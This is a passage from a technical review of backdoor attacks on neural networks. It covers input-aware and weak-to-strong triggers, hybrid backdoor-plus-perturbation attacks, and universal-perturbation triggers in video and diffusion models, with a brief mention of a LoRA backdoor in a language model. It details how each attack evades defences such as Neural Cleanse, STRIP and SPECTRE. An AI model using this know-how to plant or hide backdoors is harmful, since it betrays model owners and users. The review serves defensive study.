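The results against other defences were mixed. Februus finds the region that most influenced the prediction, cuts it out and repaints it. This reduced ASR to 0.25% for a fixed trigger, but only to between 72% and 81.7% for the dynamic ones. MNTD trains a meta-classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Its average score fell from 67.08 for fixed triggers to between 0.54 and 3.05 for dynamic ones, but at the default threshold, 98% of the 50 meta-classifiers still flagged the Random Backdoor and c-BaN models, and 74% flagged the BaN model. Salem and colleagues evaded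 MNTD only with an adaptive attack. They trained the c-BaN model to fool a meta-classifier of their own, and only one of the 50 then flagged it.

Salem and colleagues also tried their own defence, an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs each picture, which tends to remove the patch. On MNIST, it stopped the attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success by only 25% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.8%.

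### A trigger that fits only one picture

Salem and colleagues' patches can move freely from picture to picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, removed that property. Their generator g takes a picture x and returns a trigger g(x) made for it. The attacker controls training, and handles each training picture in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- With probability 0.8, he leaves the picture alone and keeps its true label.
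- With probability 0.1, he adds the picture's own trigger, g(x), and changes the label to the target class.
- With probability 0.1, he adds a trigger made for a different picture, g(x′), and keeps the true label of x.

The last case is the cross-trigger mode. It teaches the classifier to ignore a trigger that doesn't belong to the picture underneath. The generator must also produce different triggers for different pictures, which Nguyen and Tran encourage with a diversity loss:

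diversity loss = ‖x − x′‖ ÷ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The loss is large when two very different pictures receive similar triggers. The attacker adds it to the ordinary classification loss and trains the generator and classifier together.

The cross-trigger test repeats the mismatch on test pictures and measures how many the model still classifies correctly. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR with the picture's own trigger | Accuracy with another picture's trigger |
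|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| German traffic signs | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

A trigger made for one image has little effect on another, though on CIFAR-10 it still lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. The test counts every kind of error, so it doesn't measure how many of the misclassified images were assigned to the target class.

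Unlike Salem and colleagues' patches, this attack does not rely on a trigger pattern that can be reused across inputs. The cross-trigger mode trains the model not to have one, so Neural Cleanse has no such pattern to find, and its anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2 on all three datasets. STRIP fails because blending changes the picture under the trigger. The trigger and picture no longer match, so the model's predictions vary as they would for a clean input. Fine-pruning also failed, because clean accuracy was not much higher than ASR at any stage of pruning.

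Nguyen and Tran then removed parts of the training procedure to see which mattered. Without the cross-trigger mode, the CIFAR-10 model kept its clean accuracy and ASR, but its accuracy with borrowed triggers fell to around 10%, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor with an anomaly index of 9.43. The diversity loss was still in place, so varied triggers alone did not protect the backdoor from trigger inversion. The attack also had to stop one picture's trigger from working on another. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every picture, so the classifier had to give the same input two different labels, and training failed.

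Their claim that the backdoor survives heavy smoothing of the image needs more caution. They report an ASR of 99.67% at a setting where clean accuracy is 35.24%. ASR means little when clean accuracy is that low, and they don't report how many smoothed pictures the model assigns to the target class without a trigger. Another version of the attack tried to move each picture to the class after its own, which required the model to recognise the true class. The same smoothing cut that version's success rate from 93.16% to 35.29%.

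### Variety within a rule and changes of rule

When an evaluator tests the input-aware attack on new images, the triggers are also new, but they come from the generator that made the training triggers, so the test applies the same rule the classifier has already learned. The same is true of random patches drawn from the same distribution and placed at the same positions. Such tests show how a defence handles variety that was present in the model's training, but they give little information about an attacker who changes the rule after deployment.

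*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks with a fixed trigger become less effective when the trigger's appearance or position at test time differs from that in training, and proposed a defence based on this.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, examined more closely how a mismatch between training and test triggers can help the attacker, as it sometimes did in BackdoorBench. They varied the trigger's strength, such as its opacity or size, separately in training and at test time, for seven attacks on four image datasets. Models trained on a weak trigger usually responded to a stronger one, while models trained on a strong trigger often did not respond to a much weaker one. The same asymmetry appeared with real stickers and sheets of tinted plastic. They attribute it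 to stronger triggers producing larger activations in the neurons that carry the backdoor. The main exception was patch size. A larger patch can fail if it barely overlaps the pixels that the smaller one changed, as happened with some patches on CelebA.

An attacker can get poisoned examples past a defence that inspects the training data by using a faint trigger in training and a strong one after deployment. Spectral signatures found 98.6% of the poisoned training examples when the patch had an opacity of 0.9, but only 12.8% when it had an opacity of 0.4. The attacker still had an ASR of 96.5% when presenting the patch at full opacity.

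To get past a run-time defence, an attacker can train the model with a strong trigger and use a fainter one at test time. Lin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with a fully opaque square and tested it with the square at 0.7 opacity. ASR fell from 99.65% to 91.62%, but detection fell far more. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC of Scale-Up, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the defender multiplies the pixel values, fell from 0.96 to 0.62, and STRIP's fell from 0.99 to 0.80. With an even fainter square, STRIP's AUC was 0.59 and ASR was about 75%.

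The attacker can also train on two opacities at once so that the backdoor responds to a wider range of them. At best, this raised the lowest ASR across the test opacities from 10.61% to 92.77%. The paper's abstract attributes that result to mixing 1.0 and 0.1, but its table gives 92.77% for 0.7 and 0.1, and 66.98% for 1.0 and 0.1.

Neural Cleanse did well here because it inspects the model and doesn't use the attacker's test input. Its average anomaly index was at least 25 at every training opacity of 0.4 or more, where the backdoor worked at least part of the time. Lin and colleagues tried to improve the search by also accounting for a fainter copy of each candidate pattern. The modified search found smaller patterns for all the classes, so the infected class stood out less. At an opacity of 0.6, the index fell from 43.7 to 0.5, too low to flag the model.

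### One training trigger and an unseen family

Changing a trigger's opacity leaves it recognisably the same trigger. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) went further and built a family of test triggers that never appear in the victim's training data. Their attacker can poison a small share of that data but doesn't control training or know the network's design. He works on a surrogate, a model he trains on separate data.

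The attacker first searches for the only trigger he will put in the training data, which Feng and colleagues call the anchor. A good anchor makes the surrogate's internal activations for different pictures cluster tightly, well inside the region that the surrogate assigns to the target class. He then looks for variants that differ from the anchor and from each other but keep the activations close to that cluster. Finding the anchor takes about 15 minutes, and making the variants takes seconds.

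Feng and colleagues measure the attack with three quantities:

anchor ASR = ASR with the trigger used in training

family-wise ASR = average ASR over the test triggers, none of which was in training

trigger generalization gap = anchor ASR − family-wise ASR, or 0 if the difference is negative

In an invented example, the test set has 9,000 pictures from outside the target class. With the anchor trigger, the model classifies 8,820 of them as the target class, so anchor ASR is 98%. Four unseen triggers succeed on 8,640, 8,460, 8,100 and 5,400 pictures, or 96%, 94%, 90% and 60%. Family-wise ASR is the average of these four rates, 85%, and the gap is 98 − 85 = 13 percentage points. An attacker who can choose among the four would use the trigger with 96%, so the average understates what the attacker can do.

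The gap can also be misleading for a defended model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a defence cuts anchor ASR to 2% but leaves family-wise ASR at 50%. The difference is −48, so the formula gives a gap of 0. A gap of 0 normally means that unseen triggers work as well as the old one, but here the defence has blocked the old trigger and left the rest of the family working. An evaluator needs to report both ASRs alongside the gap.

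Feng and colleagues tested five network designs on each of five datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet-1K and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers) at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. At 0.5%, family-wise ASR was at least 90% in all 25 combinations of dataset and network, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points. At 1%, family-wise ASR ranged from 92.9% to 99.9%. The largest gap in any of the 75 settings was 5.4 points.

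To learn why the unseen triggers work, they compared several ways of choosing them, using CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate. The "subspace" is the limited set of directions in which the attacker lets the anchor vary.

| Test triggers | ASR (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The anchor itself | 99.5 | – |
| Variants from a trained generator | 97.1 | 2.4 |
| Random variants in the subspace, screened by activations | 93.5 | 6.0 |
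| Evenly spread variants in the subspace | 91.4 | 8.1 |
| Random variants in the subspace, unscreened | 75.0 | 24.5 |
| Variants outside the subspace | 10.1 | 89.4 |

Screening raises the ASR of random variants by 18.5 points, and the attack doesn't depend on a trained generator. Feng and colleagues describe the 10% ASR outside the subspace as close to chance. But a ten-class test set would give about 10% if it still included pictures of the target class, which their definition of ASR excludes.

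The main results also lack a clean-model control. The attacker chooses an anchor that already pushes pictures towards the target class on the surrogate, and such a pattern might do the same on a clean model. Patterns outside the subspace fail, so the poisoned model doesn't respond to just any pattern, but this doesn't show how a clean model would respond to the successful variants.

Not every backdoor generalises this way. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a language model's trigger was a citation of a particular section of an internet standard. The initial hypothesis was that the model would respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42 prefixes supported a narrower pattern instead. Lilith's attacker designs the anchor to generalise, so those results show what an attacker can achieve with effort, not how an ordinary trigger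 behaves.

### When the theory guarantees success

Feng and colleagues also prove conditions under which an unseen trigger must work, using distances between a model's internal activations. Let γ be the model's margin at the centre of the anchor's cluster, meaning the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Let ρ be a distance from that centre within which at least a share 1 − δ of pictures carrying the new trigger fall. ρ combines how far the new trigger moves the cluster's centre and how widely pictures spread around the new centre. Let L be the most that any class score can change per unit of distance.

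Over a distance ρ, the target's score can fall by at most Lρ, while a rival's can rise by at most Lρ. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2Lρ, and the target class still wins if

2Lρ < γ

A trigger that meets this condition succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. If every trigger in the family meets it, family-wise ASR is at least 1 − δ and the gap is at most δ.

The result assumes that poisoning produced a tight cluster with a positive margin in the victim's model, and that the scores change smoothly around that cluster. The attacker can measure distances only on his surrogate, so the result also assumes that those distances carry over to the victim's model with limited error. Feng and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions and don't derive them from the training process. Their implementation uses L only to interpret the geometry, so the theory doesn't certify an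 ASR for any of the models they tested. In practice, the theory is useful for identifying what a defender should change, which is either the margin or how close the new triggers are to the anchor's cluster.

### Defences that work on features

The defences that worked best against Lilith change the model's features, the internal activations from which it computes its scores. DBD separates the learning of features from the learning of labels, FST shifts the features of a finished model, and SSL-Cleanse targets backdoors in models that learn features without labels. Feng and colleagues found that all three suppressed Lilith more strongly than defences that clean each input. This fits the theory, since the triggers differ in their pixels but depend on the same region of feature space. However, the three defences often reduced clean accuracy more.

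Defences that try to recognise the attack did badly. Scale-Up and two newer detectors, IBD-PSC and Beatrix, performed close to chance, and STRIP's entropy values for clean and triggered pictures overlapped heavily.

Trigger inversion can also work on features instead of pixels. Wang, Mei and Ding (2022) observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a flat boundary in feature space tends to separate triggered inputs from clean ones, whether the trigger is a patch or a change in the whole image's style. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for that boundary and doesn't need a fixed pattern of pixels. Across seven attacks and four datasets, it distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 93% average accuracy, and it could cut ASR to 0.26% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

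Feature-based defences can miss the oldest attack, BadNets. When Lin and colleagues ran FeatureRE on a model with a fully opaque BadNets square, it classified the model as clean, while Neural Cleanse easily flagged the same kind of model. *BAN* (2024) describes a similar failure in BTI-DBF, another feature-based method, and explains that a BadNets backdoor doesn't stand out in feature space. A defence that handles changing triggers therefore still needs to be tested against a plain, fixed patch.

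## Attacks that combine a backdoor with an adversarial perturbation

In the attacks described so far, the trigger has to activate the backdoor on its own. In a hybrid attack, the attacker also adds an adversarial perturbation computed for the particular test picture, so neither the trigger nor the perturbation has to be strong enough to succeed alone. A defence that copes with each in separate tests may still fail when the same picture contains both.

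### Sharing the distance to the boundary

A model's decision boundary is where its most probable class changes. One way to measure a picture's distance from it is the margin, the true class's score minus the target class's score. In an invented example, a picture of a stop sign has a margin of 10, which the trigger lowers by 7 and the perturbation by 4. With only the trigger the margin is 3, and with only the perturbation it is 6, so the model still outputs "stop sign" in either case. Together they lower the margin to −1, and the model outputs the target class.

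Guanxiong Liu and colleagues (2021) describe AdvTrojan in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*. The attack needs both a backdoor from training and a perturbation at test time. The trigger moves the picture close to the model's decision boundary, and the perturbation moves it across. To plant the backdoor, the attacker only has to poison the training data. The backdoored model also resists perturbations of pictures that lack the trigger, so an owner who tests it for adversarial robustness may trust it more.

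Guanxiong Liu and colleagues tested AdvTrojan against Neural Cleanse, STRIP, and ensemble and certified defences, and reported success rates close to 100% in most settings. These rates aren't comparable with the ASRs in other papers. The success rate was far lower when the attacker aimed for one particular class.

### Changing the picture and the model together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied the same combination more systematically. Their attacker chooses the altered picture x and the model's weights θ together, by minimising

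loss(x, θ) + λ·(change to the picture) + ν·(change to the model's other predictions)

The first term is small when the model assigns the image x to the target class. The attacker alternates between optimizing x with the model parameters θ fixed and optimizing θ with x fixed. This reduces to an ordinary adversarial attack if the attacker can change only the image, and to poisoning if he can change only the model.

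Pang and colleagues ran all three versions on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, a 20-class subset of ImageNet and skin-lesion photographs. They expressed each kind of damage as a fraction of what the corresponding single attack needed. On the skin lesions, the adversarial attack, limited to 0.2 on this scale, reached an average confidence of about 0.25 in the target class, and poisoning with the same limit reached about 0.4. The joint attack, under both limits, exceeded 0.8. They call this the amplification effect.

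They also found a leverage effect between the size of the perturbation and the damage to other predictions, in which a small increase in one greatly reduces the other. On traffic signs, increasing the perturbation from 0 to 0.05 cut the damage by more than 0.48. The absolute reduction was tiny, because poisoning alone had lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. The effect would matter more on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points.

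Pang and colleagues explain this geometrically. To change the class of one picture, the attacker has to bulge the model's decision boundary outwards around it, and any other picture inside the bulge changes class too. If a perturbation has already moved the picture part of the way towards the boundary, a shallower bulge is enough. They approximate the bulge by a spherical cap, whose volume shrinks proportionally faster than its height. In 50 dimensions, the number they use for illustration, a shallow cap that loses 10% of its height loses about 93% of its volume.

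These experiments do not include a hybrid attack on a true backdoor. In the main experiments, the attacker alters the model to misclassify chosen pictures, so there is no reusable trigger. Pang and colleagues then applied the method to TrojanNN, a backdoor attack that tunes the trigger's pixels before retraining the model. Tuning the trigger and the model together raised ASR by 39 points on traffic signs at one trigger size and transparency. That version has a reusable trigger, but the attacker does not compute a new perturbation for each test picture.

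### Why separate tests miss the combination

A standard backdoor test shows the model the trigger without a perturbation, and a standard adversarial test perturbs pictures that have no trigger. In the stop-sign example, the model passes both tests, but neither measures what happens at a margin of −1.

Defences can also miss these combined attacks. If the trigger moves an input only partway towards the target class, Neural Cleanse may have to find a larger pattern to change the prediction, which makes the target class stand out less. STRIP blends the input with other images, which disrupts a perturbation computed for the original image. The remaining trigger may be too weak to keep the prediction constant, so the input can look clean.

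Pang and colleagues measured how an attacker can reduce one kind of detection by accepting more of another. On the ImageNet subset, increasing the perturbation from 0 to 0.35 of its full size raised the share of attacks caught by a detector of unusual inputs from 17% to 53%. It lowered the share caught by a detector of unusual models from 63% to 44%. At an intermediate setting on CIFAR-10, two input detectors caught 29% and 43% of attacks, and the model detector caught 29%. A defender who ran all three would still catch 1 − 0.71 × 0.57 × 0.71 = 71% of attacks if the detectors' misses were independent. They probably aren't independent, and the false alarms would also accumulate.

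Combining defences helped only a little. Pang and colleagues used the pattern recovered by Neural Cleanse to strengthen STRIP against their improved version of TrojanNN. STRIP's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, rose by less than 0.2.

They also retrained the altered models on adversarial examples, a common defence against perturbations. On the skin lesions, ordinary adversarial attacks then succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the joint attack still succeeded nearly 80% of the time with a maximum perturbation 30 times smaller. An owner who tested only ordinary attacks would conclude that the retraining had worked.

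### A weak trigger in training and a strong one afterwards

An attacker can also split an attack between training and test time without computing a perturbation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed such an attack against spectral signatures, activation clustering and two similar defences, all of which rely on the activations of poisoned images forming a separate cluster.

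The attacker breaks up the cluster by adding the trigger to some images but keeping their correct labels. The model then can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image. This weakens the backdoor, so the attacker compensates by using a weak trigger in training and a stronger one after deployment. In the Adaptive-Blend version, the attacker divides an overlay into 16 pieces, applies a random half of them to each poisoned image at 15% opacity, and keeps the correct label on half of those images. At test time, the attacker applies the whole overlay at 20% opacity.

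Qi and colleagues tested all four defences on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled images in the training set. Three of the defences already left the ordinary Blended attack with an ASR of at least 58.6%, so we learn little about the new design from their failure against Adaptive-Blend. The SPECTRE result is more informative because that defence had stopped all six older attacks. The table shows, in percentages, which parts of the design mattered.

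| Attack | ASR without defence | Mislabelled images SPECTRE found | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blended | 89.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Without the correctly labelled trigger images | 89.0 | 67.3 | 9.1 |
| Without the weaker, varied training triggers | 52.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |

The attack needs both parts. The last row removes the difference in strength and the random choice of pieces together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The attacker also has to limit the number of mislabelled images, because the attack became much easier to detect with 1,000 of them than with 150.

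This test-time attack isn't strictly a hybrid, because the stronger trigger is the same for every picture. A replay test would understate the attack, as it would with other faint training triggers.

Adaptive-Blend has since become a common way to test new defences. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) applies Adaptive-Blend's masking and reduced opacity to another trigger. Many poisoned images escaped detection, but mostly those with the weakest triggers. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses Adaptive-Blend and adds a variant designed against its own detector, in which the trigger for the class "dog" is a picture of a dog's face. This trigger resembles the class's genuine features but is somewhat less stealthy.

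Most older attacks weren't designed for such a mismatch. When Feng and colleagues tested a range of them on unseen variants of their triggers, most lost more of their ASR than Lilith did.

### What adversarial training does to backdoors

Since hybrid attacks depend partly on a perturbation, adversarial training looks like a natural defence. It trains the model on the worst version of each picture that a limited perturbation can produce:

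minimise over θ:  Σᵢ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of loss(f(x′), yᵢ)

Here B(xᵢ) is the set of permitted changes to training picture xᵢ, and yᵢ is the picture's label. If the training data is poisoned, yᵢ may be the attacker's label.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a backdoor stronger. Their attacker stamps a small patch on training images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. A model trained in the standard way often learns such a trigger poorly, because the rest of the image already predicts the label. The table gives percentages at a 5% poisoning rate.

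| Dataset | ASR, standard training | ASR, adversarial training | Accuracy on perturbed pictures, standard training | Accuracy on perturbed pictures, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2 | 67.2 | 0 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1 | 99.9 | 0 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 65.4 | 0.1 | 18.4 |

Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training pushes the model towards features that survive a perturbation. A patch is such a feature, and it always accompanies the target class. This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also raised the ASR of a much subtler trigger, which removes the blue from a small region, from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10.

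They also report that adversarial training defeats defences that filter the training data. On CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, 100% of the images that activation clustering removed were poisoned with standard training, against 9.6% with adversarial training. Poisoned images made up a tenth of the target class in the adversarial case, so the filter did no better than picking images at random. But the poisoned images were mislabelled in the standard case and correctly labelled in the adversarial case, which could account for some of the drop. The same problem affects their more hopeful result, that Neural Cleanse works better after adversarial training. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it left ASR at 39.3% with standard training and 1.2% with adversarial training.

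Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the outcome depends on the changes permitted in B(xᵢ). They first limited how much each pixel value could change, on a scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of a correctly labelled patch attack increased with the limit and was 100% at a limit of 12, in line with Weng and colleagues' finding. At 16 it fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Permitting small shifts in pixel positions worked much better. ASR fell to 3.0%, probably because the shifts distort the patch, and clean accuracy was 84.2%.

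Neither kind of training stops every trigger. Training on images with shifted pixels did little against Blended, but training with pixel values changed by at most 4 cut its ASR from 98.5% to 4.6%. Gao, Wu and colleagues therefore combined the two. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combined training cut average ASR from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy dropped from about 76% to 56–57% in most tests, and one version of Blended still had an ASR of 22.9%.

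Other results are also mixed. In a table in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training cuts backdoor success from 100% to between 0% and 5%. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 networks more robust to perturbations but did not lower the ASR of a trigger that was itself a universal perturbation. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes a trade-off generally observed in the literature, in which adversarial robustness may increase vulnerability to backdoors. The results with shifted pixels suggest that this trade-off does not always hold.

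Weng and colleagues measured accuracy on perturbed pictures and ASR on triggered pictures separately, and Gao, Wu and colleagues reported ASRs for the trigger alone. None of these figures measures how an adversarially trained model responds to a picture that carries both a trigger and a perturbation.

### A two-by-two test

A hybrid attack can have a high attack success rate (ASR) because the perturbation would fool any model, because the trigger is enough by itself, or because the two have a combined effect. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator can measure ASR on the same triggered images in four conditions. The figures here are invented.

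| Model | Trigger only | Trigger and perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | 25% |
| Backdoored | 15% | 90% |

The perturbation adds 24 points on the clean model and 75 points on the backdoored one. The difference is the combined effect:

combined effect = (90 − 15) − (25 − 1) = 51 points

A second comparison is with the success rate expected if the trigger and the perturbation worked independently. If they fooled the backdoored model on 15% and 25% of pictures respectively, together they would succeed on 1 − 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 36%. The measured rate of 90% is far higher.

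Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the attacker uses a larger perturbation.

| Model | Trigger only | Trigger and perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | 92% |
| Backdoored | 10% | 97% |

The combined effect is (97 − 10) − (92 − 1) = −4 points, and the same attack works on 92% of pictures without any backdoor. A paper that reported only the 97% would seem to describe a stronger hybrid attack. The negative result doesn't prove that the backdoor is harmless, because the attack already succeeds so often on the clean model that the combined effect would be −1 even if the attack succeeded every time on the backdoored model. The evaluator should shrink the perturbation until its success on the clean model is well below 100%, then run all four conditions again.

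The comparison between the backdoored and clean models is fair only if they differ in nothing but the backdoor. If the backdoored model had adversarial training, the clean one needs it too. The evaluator must also compute a new perturbation for each model, with the same size limit and number of steps. Reusing the backdoored model's perturbations on the clean model would usually make the clean model look more robust than it is. Because training runs differ by chance, the evaluator should compare several models of each kind.

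Testing the poisoned model on perturbed pictures without the trigger shows whether the trigger matters. If poisoning has made the model generally fragile, this attack would work almost as well as the combined one. In the first example, if it succeeded on 88% of pictures, the trigger would account for only 2 of the 90 points, whereas if it succeeded on 27%, most of the combined effect would depend on the trigger.

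The trigger and the perturbation can produce a positive result even if they don't interact inside the model. In the stop-sign example, their effects on the margin add up, and the picture changes class only because the total exceeds 10. This is as dangerous for a defender as an attack in which the two do interact.

The published experiments fill in only part of this table. Pang and colleagues' skin-lesion figures imply a combined effect of at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 in average confidence, since the missing fourth value can't be negative. However, their joint attack builds a different altered model from their poisoning-only attack, so some of the gain comes from that better model. For AdvTrojan, Guanxiong Liu and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a clean, adversarially trained one only on pictures without the trigger, so they don't show how the clean model responds to the trigger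 and perturbation together.

An evaluator can't assume that this missing value is low. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for trigger-like patterns in adversarially trained ImageNet models that nobody had poisoned. In models trained against small perturbations, the search consistently found small patterns with an ASR above 70%.

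## Universal perturbations as triggers, as attacks and as false alarms

The patterns in those unpoisoned ImageNet models are universal perturbations aimed at a single class. An attacker can plant such a pattern as the trigger of a backdoor, or use it against a model that has no backdoor. A defender who searches a clean model for triggers may find such a pattern and wrongly conclude that someone has tampered with the model.

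### One search for attackers and defenders

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of class as a success. An attacker who wants a particular class t solves a slightly different problem:

minimise over v:  (1/N) · Σᵢ loss(t, f(xᵢ + v)),  subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

Here x₁ to x_N are pictures from other classes, and the loss is small when the model f assigns the altered picture to t. The attacker averages the loss over many pictures, so the resulting v works on most of them. To make a visible patch instead of a faint overlay, the attacker combines each picture with the pattern using a fixed mask.

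Neural Cleanse runs nearly the same search, except that it also adjusts the mask and penalises its size. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that universal perturbations optimise the same loss as Neural Cleanse. A successful search therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not where the weakness came from.

The attacker doesn't need much data or the victim's own model. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), about 2,000 training images are enough to compute a perturbation that fools a classifier at least half the time. A universal perturbation also often works on networks with a different design or training, as reported in *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models that learn by imitating other models. An attacker can therefore compute the pattern on their own clean model and plant it in someone else's.

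### Planting the perturbation in a video model

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used this method where ordinary triggers had failed. The attacker knows the network's design and can alter some training videos, but keeps the labels correct. An older clean-label attack with a fixed patch had an ASR of 78.2% on CIFAR-10 but 1.1% on UCF-101, a collection of videos of 101 human actions.

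The attacker first trains a clean model. He then starts with a random patch of 20 by 20 pixels and optimises it over 2,000 steps. At each step he pastes the patch into the bottom right corner of ten videos from other classes and adjusts its pixels to make the model more likely to predict the target class. Next, he perturbs some videos of the target class so that their own features predict the label less well, and adds the patch. The victim trains on these videos along with the clean ones.

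The attacker poisoned 30 of the 101 training videos in the target class, about 0.3% of the whole dataset. The attack success rate was 82.2%, and ranged from 70.2% to 91.3% across ten target classes. In the same setting, a fixed patch never worked and random patterns reached at most 2.2%. The universal trigger reached 61.1% even without the extra perturbation of the target videos.

These comparisons leave out the clean-model control. The attacker optimised the patch to fool a clean model, so it may also fool an unpoisoned copy of the victim's model, and an unknown part of the 82.2% may not be due to poisoning. This is more plausible because ASR fell to almost zero when the attacker poisoned every video in the target class. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the patch imitates the class's ordinary features, which the model can't learn without clean examples.

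They also report an ASR of 68.1% when poisoned videos made up 0.001% of the dataset. That would be about a tenth of one video, which would mean that the trigger needs no poisoning. The figure was probably meant to be 0.1%.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoored model, giving it an anomaly index below 2. Spectral signatures removed 28 of the 30 poisoned videos and only 2 of the 71 clean ones. Zhao and colleagues reply that the attack still has an ASR above 40% when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. But all 30 videos were only 0.3% of the data, so this doesn't show that the remaining two would be enough for the attack to work. Retraining the model on the filtered data and measuring ASR again would have tested this.

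### The same defences against a patch and a perturbation

Li and colleagues compared defences against an ordinary 3-by-3 patch and against a universal perturbation computed on a clean model. They used CIFAR-10 and poisoned a quarter of the training set. The table gives percentages for VGG-19, one of their two network designs.

| Defence | Patch: clean accuracy | Patch: ASR | Perturbation: clean accuracy | Perturbation: ASR |
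|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 100 | 89.9 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 91.3 | 0.7 | 46.9 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 83.3 | 0.6 | 48.0 | 100 |
| Autoencoder | 86.4 | 2.1 | 84.0 | 11.6 |
| Mirroring the picture | 91.0 | 1.1 | 88.9 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking and padding | 87.6 | 1.6 | 85.0 | 12.4 |

Neural Cleanse went from almost complete success to complete failure, and it also left ASR at 100% on the other design, ResNet-34. Li and colleagues suggest that noise spread over a whole picture is much harder to reconstruct than a compact square. That can't explain the failure on video, where the trigger was a compact patch. Zhao and colleagues say Neural Cleanse failed there because the patterns it recovers affect the model's features in much the same way as the planted trigger, so nothing stands out.

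Li and colleagues conclude that fine-pruning also failed, because a perturbation computed from the whole network need not depend on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. That conclusion is fair for VGG-19, where pruning lowered accuracy by 43 points. On ResNet-34, pruning cut ASR to 1.6% and lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 87.8%, which is a poor result but hardly a failure. They also tested pruning alone, having dropped the fine-tuning step after finding that even one round of it could restore the backdoor.

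Mirroring each picture before classifying it takes almost no compute and worked well here, but only against an attacker who hadn't prepared for it. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, the patch attack kept an ASR of 100% against both mirroring and shrinking. They did not repeat this test with the universal perturbation.

### A nearly invisible trigger for image generators

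Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. An attacker can train one to produce a chosen picture whenever the starting noise contains a trigger. Earlier attacks used conspicuous triggers such as a grey box or a pair of glasses. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a faint universal perturbation.

The attacker computes the perturbation on an image classifier, not on a diffusion model. A generator network produces an additive pattern and a slight warping of the image, and training adjusts both to make the classifier err as often as possible. The attacker keeps only the additive pattern and plants it by poisoning the diffusion model's training data. On CIFAR-10, the pattern changed no pixel's value by more than 0.04, compared with 0.47 for an earlier trigger.

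With 5% of the data poisoned, the new attack had an ASR of 100%, against 56% for an earlier attack called VillanDiffusion. This gap seems inconsistent with another table in the paper, where both attacks score 0.99 at 5% poisoning for how closely the generated picture resembles the attacker's (1 is identical). The new attack's advantage is clearer at 2% poisoning, where it scores 0.96 and VillanDiffusion scores about 0.01.

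The same table includes a clean-model control, with a poisoning rate of zero, where the score is 0.0004. The clean diffusion model doesn't produce the attacker's picture, so the poisoning must be responsible. This rules out the alternative explanation that remained open for the video attack.

Two defences that reconstruct triggers, Elijah and TERD, failed completely. Elijah detected none of the backdoored models at poisoning rates from 5% to 90%, and ASR stayed at 100%. Han and colleagues define the "false positive rate" as the share of triggered noise that TERD correctly detects, so the 0% they report means that TERD detected none of it.

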